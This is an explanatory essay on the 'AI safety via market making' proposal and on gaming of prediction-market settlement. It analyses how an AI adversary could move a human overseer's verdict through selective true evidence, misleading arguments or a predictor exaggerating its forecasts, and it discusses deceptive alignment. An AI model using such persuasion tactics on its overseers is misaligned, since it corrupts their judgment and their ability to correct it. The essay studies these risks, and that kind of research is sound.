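# Persuading the human overseer to move the settlement in AI market-making schemes

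## How a market on a human's final judgment works

In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed training two models together to get true answers from an AI model that knows more than the person checking it. One model predicts what a human will conclude about a question after hearing the arguments, and the other is rewarded for finding arguments that move the prediction. The name comes from financial markets, where a market maker states a price and stands ready to trade at it.

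Much of the training of language models already relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rate highly. But a rater can only reward what looks right to her. If the model has learned most of the literature on a drug and she has read none of it, a wrong answer that looks right will be rated as highly as a correct one. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) compare it to a problem in the economics of selling information. The seller always knows something the buyer doesn't, so the price the buyer offers reflects her superficial preferences and may be far from what she would pay if she knew everything.

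Some questions can be settled by waiting to see what happens. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can be paid according to whether it rains, using a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula under which she does best by reporting the probability she believes. But someone has to judge whether a new law would do more harm than good, or whether a long program is safe to run tonight, because those answers are needed before the outcome is known.

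### From events to verdicts

In a prediction market, people trade shares in a future event. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose "yes" shares in "the factory will close by June" cost 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects each share to be worth 50 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% buys "no" shares at 70 cents, which pushes it down. The price stops moving roughly where traders see no more money to be made, which is why people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. In June somebody checks whether the factory closed, and the shares pay out. This last step, which fixes how much each share pays, is called settlement.

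Hubinger's scheme keeps all of this but changes the event. Traders bet on what one particular person, the overseer, will conclude about the factory closing after she reads the arguments, rather than on whether it will close. The market settles at her final probability, so if she ends at 0.60, a "yes" share is in effect worth 60 cents.

Settling a market on the overseer's final judgment makes it possible to run markets on questions whose answers won't be known in time. It also lets traders influence the settlement just by writing something the overseer will read, whereas tampering with the factory market would require doing something to a factory.

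In Hubinger's version of market making, only a human's opinion settles the market, whether or not it matches the ground truth. Descriptions of market making sometimes omit this. For example, *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies the idea to groups of language models, describes prices converging on a collective belief about "ground truth" and contrasts the method with contests of persuasion.

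### The procedure, step by step

The scheme builds on AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Hubinger keeps the human judge and the arguments but replaces the two debaters with a market maker, M, and an adversary, Adv, which acts as the trader.

For a yes-or-no question, one run of training goes like this:

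1. M reads the question and states a price between 0 and 1, its prediction of the overseer's verdict.
2. Adv reads the same question and writes an argument, choosing whatever will move M's price the most in either direction.
3. The argument goes into the transcript, under the question.
4. M reads the longer transcript and states a new price. Adv writes another argument, and the loop continues.
5. The loop stops when M's price settles down, or when it reaches a set number of rounds.
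6. The overseer (H in Hubinger's notation) reads the whole transcript and gives her verdict.

Adv can also query M freely while it writes, on any question and any transcript, so it can test an argument on M before committing to it.

Training minimizes two losses, one for M and one for Adv. M's loss at each step measures how badly the price at that step predicted the verdict. The first price counts as well as the last, so M does best by predicting the final verdict before any arguments. Adv's loss is the negative of the distance between M's prices before and after Adv's argument, so a larger move in either direction lowers the loss.

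Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) describes the same setup more briefly. M learns to predict what the overseer will conclude after seeing Adv's output, and Adv learns to produce output that changes M's prediction. Adv is rewarded for moving that prediction, which serves as the market price, so the overseer's verdict affects Adv only indirectly. But M has learned from past verdicts which arguments sway this overseer, and a well-trained M will barely change its prediction in response to an argument that wouldn't persuade her.

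When training ends, the developers keep M and discard Adv. Hubinger doubts that Adv would be of much use, because its objective keeps changing as M takes each successful argument into account in its next estimate. M should work as an oracle that answers a user's question with the probability the overseer would have reached, without anyone having to produce the arguments.

A yes-or-no oracle is of limited use, especially if it gives no reasons and will sometimes be wrong. Hubinger extends the scheme to open questions by having M assign a probability to every text the overseer might write as her final answer, a task that suits a language model. The loop stays the same, but M's loss now measures how well this distribution predicted the answer she wrote.

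### Three rounds with invented prices

Suppose the question is whether a software update opens a security hole, and the overseer is a competent programmer who has not read the code. M's opening price is 0.30.

Adv points to a line where text typed by a user goes straight into a database command, and M's price jumps to 0.80. In the second round, Adv can move the price most by countering its first argument, so it argues that an earlier part of the program already strips dangerous characters from that text. The price falls to 0.55. In the third round, Adv finds only a remark about the programmer's good record, which nudges the price to 0.54. The price has settled, so the loop stops. The overseer reads all three arguments and gives a verdict of 0.60.

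We can measure M's loss with a standard penalty for bad predictions, the logarithmic loss. For a price *p* and a verdict *v*, it is −*v* ln *p* − (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *v*.

| Transcript so far | M's price | Adv's reward for the latest argument | M's loss, given a verdict of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.30 | – | 0.87 |
| Plus the unsafe line | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
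| Plus the earlier filter | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Plus the programmer's record | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

(The lowest loss M could have had is 0.67, from a price of exactly 0.60. It isn't zero because the verdict itself leaves the question open.)

Adv argued both sides within two rounds and was rewarded each time. Because it has no position to defend, it can earn a reward by rebutting its own earlier argument. M's largest loss came from its opening price. Over many similar questions, training should teach M to open near 0.60, where this overseer tends to end up after such updates. Adv's rewards would then shrink toward zero, though critics doubt that training would converge there.

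The table has no column for whether the update really does open a hole, because neither loss uses that fact.

### Why Hubinger wants both models myopic

Hubinger calls a model myopic if it considers only the current step's reward when choosing what to do. His scheme requires both models to be myopic, for somewhat different reasons.

If Adv planned ahead, it might release its information in tiny pieces over many rounds to earn more in total. This problem had already defeated an older scheme that paid an untrusted expert whenever her evidence changed the buyer's mind. A myopic Adv has no reason to save anything for later, so whichever way it decides to push the price, it should put everything that pushes that way into the current argument.

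M needs the same restriction, even though it only makes predictions, because those predictions can affect what it is predicting. Adv uses M's predictions to choose its arguments, and the overseer may use them too. If M looked ahead, it could learn to output prices that steer the process toward verdicts that are easy to predict. Hubinger wants M to give the prediction it would give if nobody were going to act on it.

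Hubinger's larger worry behind both cases is what he calls deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training in order to get deployed and then behaves differently. Only a model that cares about what happens after the present task has a reason to do this. Many training schemes therefore need models that ignore everything beyond the current episode (one whole run of the task), and Hubinger thinks this is very hard to verify. Once a model plans several steps ahead, an inspector has to work out whether the plan stops at the end of the episode. Market making allows a stricter condition, that the model does not plan across steps at all. The inspector then only has to detect whether it does, which Hubinger suspects is considerably easier.

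Hubinger counts this as one of the scheme's main advantages, but the training loop doesn't guarantee it. Rewarding Adv step by step removes one incentive to plan ahead, but the trained model may still do so. Hubinger therefore adds another term to each model's loss, based on the overseer's own check for signs of non-myopic behavior. She makes this check with M's help, so M helps to check both Adv and itself. The hope is that M becomes a better assistant as its predictions improve, but the check depends on M remaining trustworthy in the meantime.

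*From Competition to Coordination* uses "myopic" in a different sense from Hubinger. Its agents are blind to past information, while Hubinger's models read the entire transcript but disregard future reward.

### "Manipulations" become arguments

The idea for the procedure came from thinking about dishonest trading. Hubinger imagines a trader who has too little money to move the market price by trading but can change how likely the event is. In the factory market, she might own a company that supplies the factory's parts. She buys "yes" shares at 30 cents and then stops the deliveries, which raises the chance of closure to 80% and makes each share worth 80 cents. If she could rescue the factory instead, she would buy "no" shares before doing so. Either way, her profit grows with the gap between the market price and the event's probability after she acts.

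If traders like her are watching a market and its price stays still, apparently none of them has a profitable action left. Hubinger infers that the price is then roughly the probability of the event after every possible manipulation, "even if those actions haven't actually been taken yet."

Hubinger then takes the event to be what the overseer will think about the question. The actions that can change it are now pieces of text shown to her, so he writes that "manipulations" become arguments. The stable price becomes a prediction of what she would think after seeing all the possible arguments on either side. He describes this as a sort of reflective equilibrium, the view a person would hold once she had considered everything relevant.

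He notes that the analogy is loose in one place, because a real training run has only so many rounds. He answers that if the run continues until the price converges, no single further argument could move it much, since Adv would otherwise have used that argument. This reasoning only covers arguments taken one at a time. Adv would have to put two arguments that only work together into the same message, because a myopic Adv won't use one round to prepare for the next.

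The substitution also removes the distinction ordinary markets have between learning about an event and changing it. One trader might buy shares after discovering that the factory is secretly bankrupt, while another buys shares and cuts off the factory's supply of parts. Regulators can at least try to permit the first and forbid the second. When the event is the overseer's verdict, telling her a relevant fact changes the event, and so does telling her a well-made falsehood. If either would move M's price from 0.30 to 0.80, Adv earns 0.50 whichever it uses.

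Hubinger writes that market making, like debate, can have "deceptive equilibria," in which false arguments convince the human more than true ones do. He still expects it to do at least as well as debate, because its price has to hold up against every argument Adv can produce, while a debate shows the judge only the two most convincing positions. This protects the overseer only if Adv can find the arguments that expose a falsehood and those arguments convince her.

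## What counts as gaming the settlement

Hubinger's dishonest trader, whose trades are too small to move the price, can work out in advance what each way of changing the event is worth to her. Call the price of a "yes" share *p*, her budget *b*, and the value at which the market will settle after she acts *q*. Her budget buys *b*/*p* "yes" shares, and each ends up worth *q*. Subtract the *b* she spent, and

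profit from buying "yes" = *bq*/*p* − *b* = *b*(*q* − *p*)/*p*

A "no" share costs 1 − *p* and ends up worth 1 − *q*, so in the same way

profit from buying "no" = *b*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − *b* = *b*(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*)

Now suppose the market settles at an overseer's verdict on whether a bridge is unsafe, and the true answer is no. "Yes" shares trade at 40 cents and "no" shares at 60 cents, and a trader has $100. She could buy about 167 "no" shares and then send the overseer an honest inspection report, which would bring the verdict down to 0.10. Each share would pay 90 cents, for a profit of $50. Or she could buy 250 "yes" shares and then send a stirring account of a bridge that collapsed in another country, which would bring the verdict up to 0.70. Each share would pay 70 cents, for a profit of $75.

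Both messages move the verdict by 0.30. The misleading one earns more only because "yes" shares were cheaper. At an opening price of 0.60, moves of the same size would earn more on "no". But at 0.40, even if the trader completely convinced the overseer that the bridge was safe, taking the verdict to 0, she would earn only $67, which is less than the misleading message earns.

Adv's reward in *AI safety via market making* does not include the bonus for buying the cheaper side. If M correctly predicts the effect of each message, the inspection report and the story of the collapse both earn Adv 0.30.

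Neither formula has a term for whether the bridge is safe. The truth can affect the profit only through *q*, and only if true evidence moves this overseer further than false evidence does. That depends on her persuadability, meaning how her verdict responds to sound and unsound arguments.

### Four things a trader can do

People use "market manipulation" for several things, only some of which change the settlement. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) separates manipulating a price from manipulating an outcome. A rich supporter manipulates a price when she buys heavily in an election market to make her candidate look stronger. Unless looking stronger wins the candidate some votes, the vote doesn't change, so she can expect to lose money on the shares she overpaid for.

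The counterpart in market making is a text that shifts M's prediction but would not sway the overseer. Adv earns reward from such texts only until M learns from the overseer's verdicts to ignore them.

Trading on private knowledge doesn't change the settlement either. In January 2026 an anonymous user of Polymarket, a large online prediction market, won $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, hours before US forces seized him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). If somebody had tipped the bettor off, the trade was unfair to whoever took the other side, but it moved the price toward the true outcome. Adv holds no shares, so it can't profit from a fact it keeps to itself.

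A trader can also change the outside event. A referee can bet on a match and then decide it, and a software engineer can bet that a product will ship late and then work slowly.

A trader can also leave the event alone and change the mind of whoever rules on what happened. In an ordinary market, the ruling then differs from the event, and people who know what really happened can at least complain. In Hubinger's scheme, the event being predicted is the judge's ruling, so changing the judge's mind changes the outcome, and Adv has no other way to affect the settlement.

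### What an outside event does for a market

In October 2024 Polymarket ran a market on whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, went through the evidence that reached traders in the days before the broadcast. Four items were fakes, among them a forged leak of the closing credits and a forged email from an HBO executive. None of the four moved the price materially. Genuine news did, above all a film review that disclosed the name, Peter Todd. (So did one wrong guess, by a man who had appeared in the trailer.)

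No forgery could change the name in the film, so a trader who bought because of one and held her position would lose her money when the film aired. That gave everyone a reason to check for forgeries.

This was also a market on somebody's opinion, and it would have settled on Todd even if the film was wrong about who invented Bitcoin. But traders couldn't change that opinion, because the filmmakers had reached their conclusion before trading began, whereas the overseer in market making reaches hers by reading what the trader writes.

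Chakraborty and Das studied a market whose anchor is weak because the traders decide the outcome. In their model, Alice and Bob each hold a private clue, a 0 or a 1, about the quality of something, such as a course they both took. Alice trades first. Bob then either trades or, with a probability they both know, stays out. Afterwards each votes 0 or 1, and the market settles at the average of the two votes. The market pays each trader for how much better her price predicts that average than the price before her trade did. If Bob stayed out, he votes according to his clue. Anyone who traded votes whichever way earns the most.

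If Bob is likely enough to stay out, Alice has to forecast an honest vote. Her most profitable price is then her real expectation of the average, and an observer can usually infer her clue from it. If Bob is likely to trade, they do better by colluding. Under a logarithmic payment rule, Alice might move the price from 0.50 to 0.20 and plan to vote 0. Bob then earns enough from moving the price to 0 and voting 0 to make this worthwhile, whatever his clue was. Alice takes about 68% of their joint profit.

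In the collusive case, the closing price perfectly forecasts the vote but reflects nothing Bob knew. Anyone who compared this market's prices with its settlements would find no errors.

Honest prices require a high chance of abstention. In an example where each clue is wrong 40% of the time, Bob has to be more than 83% likely to abstain. If clues are wrong only 10% of the time, he has to be more than 96% likely to abstain. These figures are for a model with two voters, and the paper only sketches what happens with more.

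Hubinger's overseer, like the Bob who stays out of the market, has no shares and no reason to give any verdict except the one she believes. But Bob's honest vote anchors the price because it repeats his clue, and Alice can't change it. The overseer bases her verdict on what she already knew and on what Adv tells her.

### When reports and votes decide who gets paid

Polymarket sends contested bets to a vote among people who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Voters who side with the final result earn rewards, and those who don't may lose tokens. Rahman and colleagues note that a rational voter therefore tries to agree with the majority. The truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on, but a voter who sees a very large holder backing the wrong answer may vote the same way. At the time of their survey, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes.

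In one disputed market, traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April 2025. CoinDesk (2025) reported that "yes" went from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, and that the $7 million market settled as "yes" even though there was no official agreement. Many users suspected that a large token holder was responsible.

Some of the voters also bet. A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (reported in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, and The Defiant, 2026). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the contract. These voters are in the same position as the Bob who trades, though having a stake doesn't show that any of them voted dishonestly.

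Bettors who have no vote can try to influence the evidence instead. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported in a short post that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under its rules an intercepted missile didn't count. Some bettors argued that the explosion came from the remains of an interception, so Fabian's post became evidence in a dispute he didn't know about.

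Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, described what followed. Strangers wrote to ask for a correction, politely at first. Somebody circulated a forged screenshot of an email in which he appeared to admit the mistake. A colleague at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request to change the report, then learned that the acquaintance had placed bets. The acquaintance offered the colleague a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian. A man calling himself Haim, who said he stood to lose $900,000, later threatened Fabian's life and described his family. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

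About $200,000 was at stake when March 10 ended. Bettors put in another $7 million during the dispute, and The Philadelphia Inquirer observes that they were in effect betting on how the token holders would rule. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that once traders distrust the settlement, the price mixes the event's probability with their beliefs about what the judges will decide. In AI market making, the price is designed to be only a prediction of what the overseer will decide.

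### Telling informing from manipulating

The first email Fabian received asked him to correct a factual error. He was confident there was none, given the size of the blast and what the Israeli military had told him. But if the object had been a piece of an interceptor, the bettor would have been right to ask for a correction, and would have profited from making the record more accurate. So a profit motive can't be what makes a message manipulative.

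A ban on lying doesn't draw the line either. Take the software update again, but suppose that it does open a security hole and that the overseer starts at 0.50. Adv could send her any of these:

- *A misleading true statement.* The update passed all 400 of the company's tests. (None of them touched the file that changed.) She drops to 0.20.
- *A bad argument for the true conclusion.* The update is unusually large, and large updates nearly always open holes. The rule is invented, but she rises to 0.80.
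- *A vivid presentation of sound evidence.* A screen recording shows an attacker typing one line into the login page, after which patients' medical records scroll past. She rises to 0.95, where a dry description of the same flaw would have taken her to 0.85.

We can judge attempts to persuade the overseer by whether they moved her verdict toward the truth, whether she would keep that verdict if she had full information, and whether she would endorse the way she reached it.

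| Message | Toward the truth? | Survives full information? | Would she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 tests | No | No | No, once she learns what the tests missed |
| The size of the update | Yes | Yes, for other reasons | No |
| The recording | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Movement toward the truth is the easiest of these to measure, at least in an experiment, where researchers can choose questions whose answers they know. In real use, nobody knows the answer. Under this test, a poor reason also counts as informing the overseer if it happens to move her toward the truth. If the changed file had been harmless, the remark about the tests would have counted, though it would have been just as poor a reason.

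An honest sequence of arguments can lead away from the truth for a while, as when the report of an unsafe line comes before news of the filter, so the test makes sense only when applied to the final verdict.

A single case can't expose overconfidence on a question that stays uncertain. Suppose the question is whether criminals will exploit the hole this month, and all the evidence available today supports an answer of 60%, but the recording moves the overseer to 95%. If the attack happens, 95% looks better than 60%, and only many such questions would show that she is too sure.

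Asking whether the verdict would survive full information deals with that problem, because 0.95 would fall back to 0.60. This test is also the closest to Hubinger's aim of reflective equilibrium. But no overseer will ever read everything relevant, and a commenter on Hubinger's proposal objected that Adv searches for the arguments that are most persuasive in a particular direction, rather than the most relevant ones. The test also doesn't rule out the invented rule about large updates, because it depends only on the overseer's final verdict.

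That rule does harm even though the conclusion is true. The overseer may apply it to the next update, and M has learned that arguments based on an update's size persuade her. If the next large update is harmless, Adv can use the same argument to lead her to the wrong conclusion.

Of the three tests, only her endorsement catches this, but her answer depends on when we ask. People who have just been persuaded tend to approve of what persuaded them, so she would first have to learn what was wrong with the message or missing from it. It seems fairer to ask whether she would still let the message count, knowing all its faults, than whether she objects to Adv's reason for choosing it. Adv picks every message, including the recording, for its effect on M's price, so if she objected to that, she would have to reject the sound evidence too. She would presumably accept the chance to watch the attack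 happen but refuse ominous music behind it. Haim's threats fail this test even if he was right about the missile.

Settlement gaming here means profiting by changing the verdict without bringing it closer to the truth. This definition uses the first of these tests, which is practical because a researcher can count the cases. It misses part of the problem, though, because it doesn't count bad arguments that happen to lead to the right answer.

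### M's interest in a predictable verdict

M can gain from changing the verdict too, if its forecasts reach the overseer. For a verdict *v*, its lowest possible logarithmic loss is

−*v* ln *v* − (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *v*)

which is 0.693 at a verdict of 0.5 and 0.325 at 0.9. It is also 0.325 at 0.1. M does better with an overseer who ends up nearly sure, and it makes no difference what she is sure of.

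Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that affects the thing it forecasts. For example, a published inflation forecast can change how people spend, and so change inflation. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic loss, gives a better expected score when the outcome probabilities are more lopsided. A forecaster with some influence over the outcome can therefore gain by making the probabilities more lopsided.

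Whether M gains by exaggerating its price depends on how far the overseer moves toward that price after seeing it. Suppose she would give 0.50 if left alone. If M states 0.50, its loss is 0.693. If M states 0.90 and she moves halfway, to 0.70, M's loss rises to 0.765. If she moves four fifths of the way, to 0.82, the loss drops to 0.50. An overseer that deferential gives M a reason to exaggerate, and the price it states is then an inaccurate forecast of the verdict it produces. Hudson lists this inaccuracy as a separate danger, since the best-scoring performative predictions usually stop being accurate once people have reacted to them.

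Hudson's hospital example shows how much harm this can do. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk, which extra care would cut to 20%. The best-scoring prediction for these patients is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that they get no extra care. As a result, 90% of them die, and the prediction is off by only 20 percentage points.

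Ordinary training wouldn't necessarily teach M to do this. If the developers treat each verdict as a fixed target when they adjust M, the adjustment doesn't directly reward M for influencing the verdict. But Hudson describes other ways the behavior could arise. For example, a model could learn to search for whichever prediction will score best, or it could learn from past data and then be used where its forecasts have effects. Hubinger demands that M be myopic, which is intended to rule out such behavior.

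The developers could also hide M's prices until the overseer has given her verdict. That would remove M's most direct influence on her, but Adv uses M to choose its arguments, so M's predictions would still affect what she reads.

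## Choosing which true evidence to show, and when

The remark about the 400 passed tests was entirely true, but it lowered the overseer's estimate. This is selective disclosure, which means showing someone only true information, chosen to lead her to a wrong conclusion.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a small example in which a seller of information earns more by leaving something out. They give only the probabilities, which are illustrated here with a story about a used car. A buyer pays an inspector for information about whether the car will break down within a year. Before she hears anything, the probability is 10%. The inspector has found that the engine used to leak oil and that a garage has since replaced the worn seal. Learning only about the leak would raise the probability to 40%, but learning about both the leak and the repair would raise it to 20%.

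The buyer has to state a probability, and her score will be the natural logarithm of whatever probability she gave to what actually happens. Once she has seen a piece of information, she values it by how much she expects it to improve that score. If it moves her from 0.1 to a new belief *q*, its value to her is

*q* ln(*q*/0.1) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.9)

and the inspector earns that amount. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh define value this way, but in the example itself they compare only ln(*q*/0.1), which is the buyer's gain if the car does break down. The choice of measure makes no difference to what the inspector should do. Nor would it help to pay him as market making pays Adv, by the distance moved.

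| What the inspector shows | Buyer's belief | Gain if the car breaks down | Expected gain | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | 0.40 | 1.386 | 0.311 | 0.30 |
| The leak and the new seal | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.044 | 0.10 |

So he doesn't mention the seal. The full evidence supports 20%, and the buyer has gone from 10 points too low to 20 points too high, so she would have done better to hear nothing. Calculated at 20%, her expected score has fallen by about 0.047, although she believes it has risen by 0.311.

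Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar problem about sampling in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. The overseer has to estimate the sum of 100 numbers. Adv tells her that it drew two of them at random, that they were 20 and 30, and that she should therefore expect a total of about 2,500. The real total is about 1,000, and Adv picked two of the largest numbers on the list. In Shah's version, Adv lies about drawing the numbers at random, but it could probably leave that claim out. If it says only that the list contains a 20 and a 30, an unwary reader may well still treat them as typical. Shah worries that Adv has a reason to send the message even if it moves her estimate only slightly away from the right answer.

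### What a skeptical reader can infer from silence

Economists have a well-known reply to all this, which is that a sensible reader will treat silence as bad news.

Suppose people are selling used phones whose batteries hold 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of their original charge, with each kind equally common. Every seller has a certificate with the true figure and can either show it or withhold it. If nobody showed one, buyers would assume the average, 80%, so sellers of the 90% and 100% phones would do better by showing theirs. A phone without a certificate must then be at 60%, 70% or 80%, so buyers assume 70%, and sellers of the 80% phones show their certificates too. The average of the remaining phones is 65%, so sellers of the 70% phones also show theirs. Only sellers of the 60% phones have nothing to gain by showing a certificate, so buyers can infer that any phone without one is at 60%.

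This is the unraveling argument. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

This also works on the car inspector. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's table, a leak with the old seal still in place means a 50% chance of a breakdown. An inspector who had found the old seal would say so, because 50% earns him more than 40%. So if he mentions the leak but not the seal, the buyer should conclude that the garage replaced the seal and settle on 20%, which means the inspector gains nothing by hiding the replacement.

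To reason this way, the buyer has to know that the inspector looked at the seal. She also has to be able to verify what he does show her, or he could simply invent an old seal. And she has to stop and draw the inference. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, describe two of these needs as prior knowledge of the relevant variables and strategic sophistication. They found that competition between informed parties can reduce or even eliminate both needs if the parties' interests are opposed enough. (Adv might supply some of that competition itself, by correcting its own earlier arguments.)

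When the trader knows far more than the overseer, verification is probably the easiest part of this to preserve. A programmer can open the file and see the unsafe line, even if she would never have found it herself. Verification gets harder when the evidence is a simulation she can't rerun or a proof she can't follow.

Knowing what Adv could have shown is much harder, and the setup more or less assumes that the overseer doesn't know it. The programmer who hears about the 400 tests hasn't read the code, so she doesn't know that the tests never touched one of the changed files. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that if we could list every possible state of the world in advance, we could get an AI to reveal which one we are in by penalizing it heavily for refusing. But the commenter expected this to be practically impossible in most cases, and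 thought that getting a truthful answer was the bigger challenge.

A further problem is that Adv may not have room to disclose everything. A phone certificate has one number on it, so a seller who wants to disclose everything can. In Shah's comments on adding up 100 numbers, each argument may refer to only two of them. Even a perfectly honest Adv would have to leave the other 98 out of any one message, so the overseer can't infer anything from the omission.

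Even if the overseer suspects that Adv is holding something back, she still has to decide how far to discount the evidence it showed her. According to Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoner's Dilemma*, when a brilliant friend defends a view you find absurd, his arguments should persuade you only if they are even better than you would expect from someone so brilliant. The rule is sound, but to apply it to Adv, the overseer would need to know how good a case a system much more capable than she is could make for a false conclusion. If she guesses too low, Adv can mislead her. If she ignores everything short of proof, she throws away the sound evidence too, which defeats the purpose of the scheme.

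The overseer can't rely on Adv's apparent candor either. *Strategic Argumentation* describes an advertisement for the software dBase IV that argued it was the better product while disclosing that it cost more than its competitors and handled errors worse. If the overseer takes an admitted weakness as a sign that she has heard everything, Adv has a reason to admit small weaknesses.

Formal models often assume this difficulty away. Little (2023), in an overview of formal approaches to persuasion, considers only targets who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. These assumptions are reasonable for studying how persuasion affects an ideal reader, but they are less likely to hold for a person reading a transcript written by a more capable AI.

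M's extra information doesn't protect the overseer, because M's job is to forecast her verdict. M may have full information about the new seal, but if she is going to end at 0.40 because nobody will tell her about it, then 0.40 is the right price. Without a better-informed reader, the settlement rule would have to limit what a trader can gain by withholding evidence.

### Moving a reader who overlooks nothing

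Meeting all the conditions for unraveling would not fully protect an overseer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender who designs the evidence can influence a fully rational reader to the sender's advantage, even when the reader knows exactly what the sender is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor must by law report the full outcome.

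With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better by choosing a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for a conviction because the model assumes the judge convicts when the odds are even. She therefore convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 of those 60 are guilty.

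Nobody has deceived her. Her belief ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the 0.3 she started with, as Bayes' rule requires. But the investigation hasn't reduced the number of mistakes she makes, because she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

Adv's reward should push it away from designing evidence like this and toward revealing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's best strategy depends on how his payoff curves as the reader's belief changes. If the payoff is concave (it bends downward), he does best by revealing nothing. If it is convex (it bends upward), he does best by revealing everything, because spreading the reader's beliefs toward 0 and 1 raises his average payoff. The prosecutor's payoff is neither, since it jumps from 0 to 1 where the judge becomes willing to convict. Adv's reward is convex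 because it is the distance from the current price, which forms a V shape.

We can check this with the prosecutor's numbers. Suppose he earned the distance the judge's belief moved from 0.3, in either direction. The test he designed to get convictions moves her belief up by 0.2 in 60% of cases and down by 0.3 in 40%, for an average of 0.24. A test that always revealed the truth would move it up by 0.7 in 30% of cases and down by 0.3 in 70%, for an average of 0.42, so he would order that test instead.

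This is a point in favor of rewarding movement, but it depends on an assumption that market making doesn't satisfy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender commits to an investigation before he knows the result, which he can't distort or hide. Adv, by contrast, reads the evidence before deciding what to show. The car inspector's reward is convex too, but he still hides the new seal because he already knows when he chooses that showing it would cost him money. A prosecutor who could order ten tests and report only the one he liked would also be disclosing evidence selectively.

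An economist new to AI alignment started the LessWrong discussion by asking whether the curvature result could help us learn from persuasive AI. Someone replied that an AI's messages might lead the judge not to update by Bayes' rule, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

Adv also knows its audience better than the prosecutor in these models does, because it can try out each draft on M first. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor knows what the judge believes before the trial. The inexperienced prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) doesn't, and knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants.

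### Paying a liar for each change of mind

So far the trader has sent only one message. If it earns something each time the overseer's view shifts, it also has to choose the order in which it releases what it knows.

Market making resembles an older scheme that the researcher Katja Grace proposed in *How to buy a truth from a liar*. The scheme applies when you want the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan, from someone who has a lot of evidence but whom you don't trust. You can verify any item he shows you, but he chooses which items to show and could probably make a case for either answer. Grace proposes paying him each time you change your mind within a set period.

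She argues that he can't profitably leave you with the wrong answer. If you currently think "yes" but all his evidence together would lead you to "no", he can earn one more payment by showing you the rest. So his best strategy ends with you at the correct conclusion, though you may not have seen all the evidence by then. She thinks this requires only that you have some chance of changing your mind when you get all of it. He doesn't have to share or even understand your values, so she thinks it should also work for questions about what you ought to do.

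Grace also noticed that the buyer could cheat by privately accepting the evidence but refusing to admit that it changed her mind. Grace's fix is to tie the stated belief to a decision. If the buyer still says the plan is good when the period ends, she has to go through with it.

Her argument needs enough time for that last correction. Suppose you start at "no", the full evidence supports "no", and there is time for only one message. The expert then earns a payment by showing you only the evidence for "yes", and you still believe "yes" when the period ends.

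According to *AI safety via market making*, Paul Christiano eventually judged the scheme untenable because an expert with plenty of time would split their information into arbitrarily small pieces.

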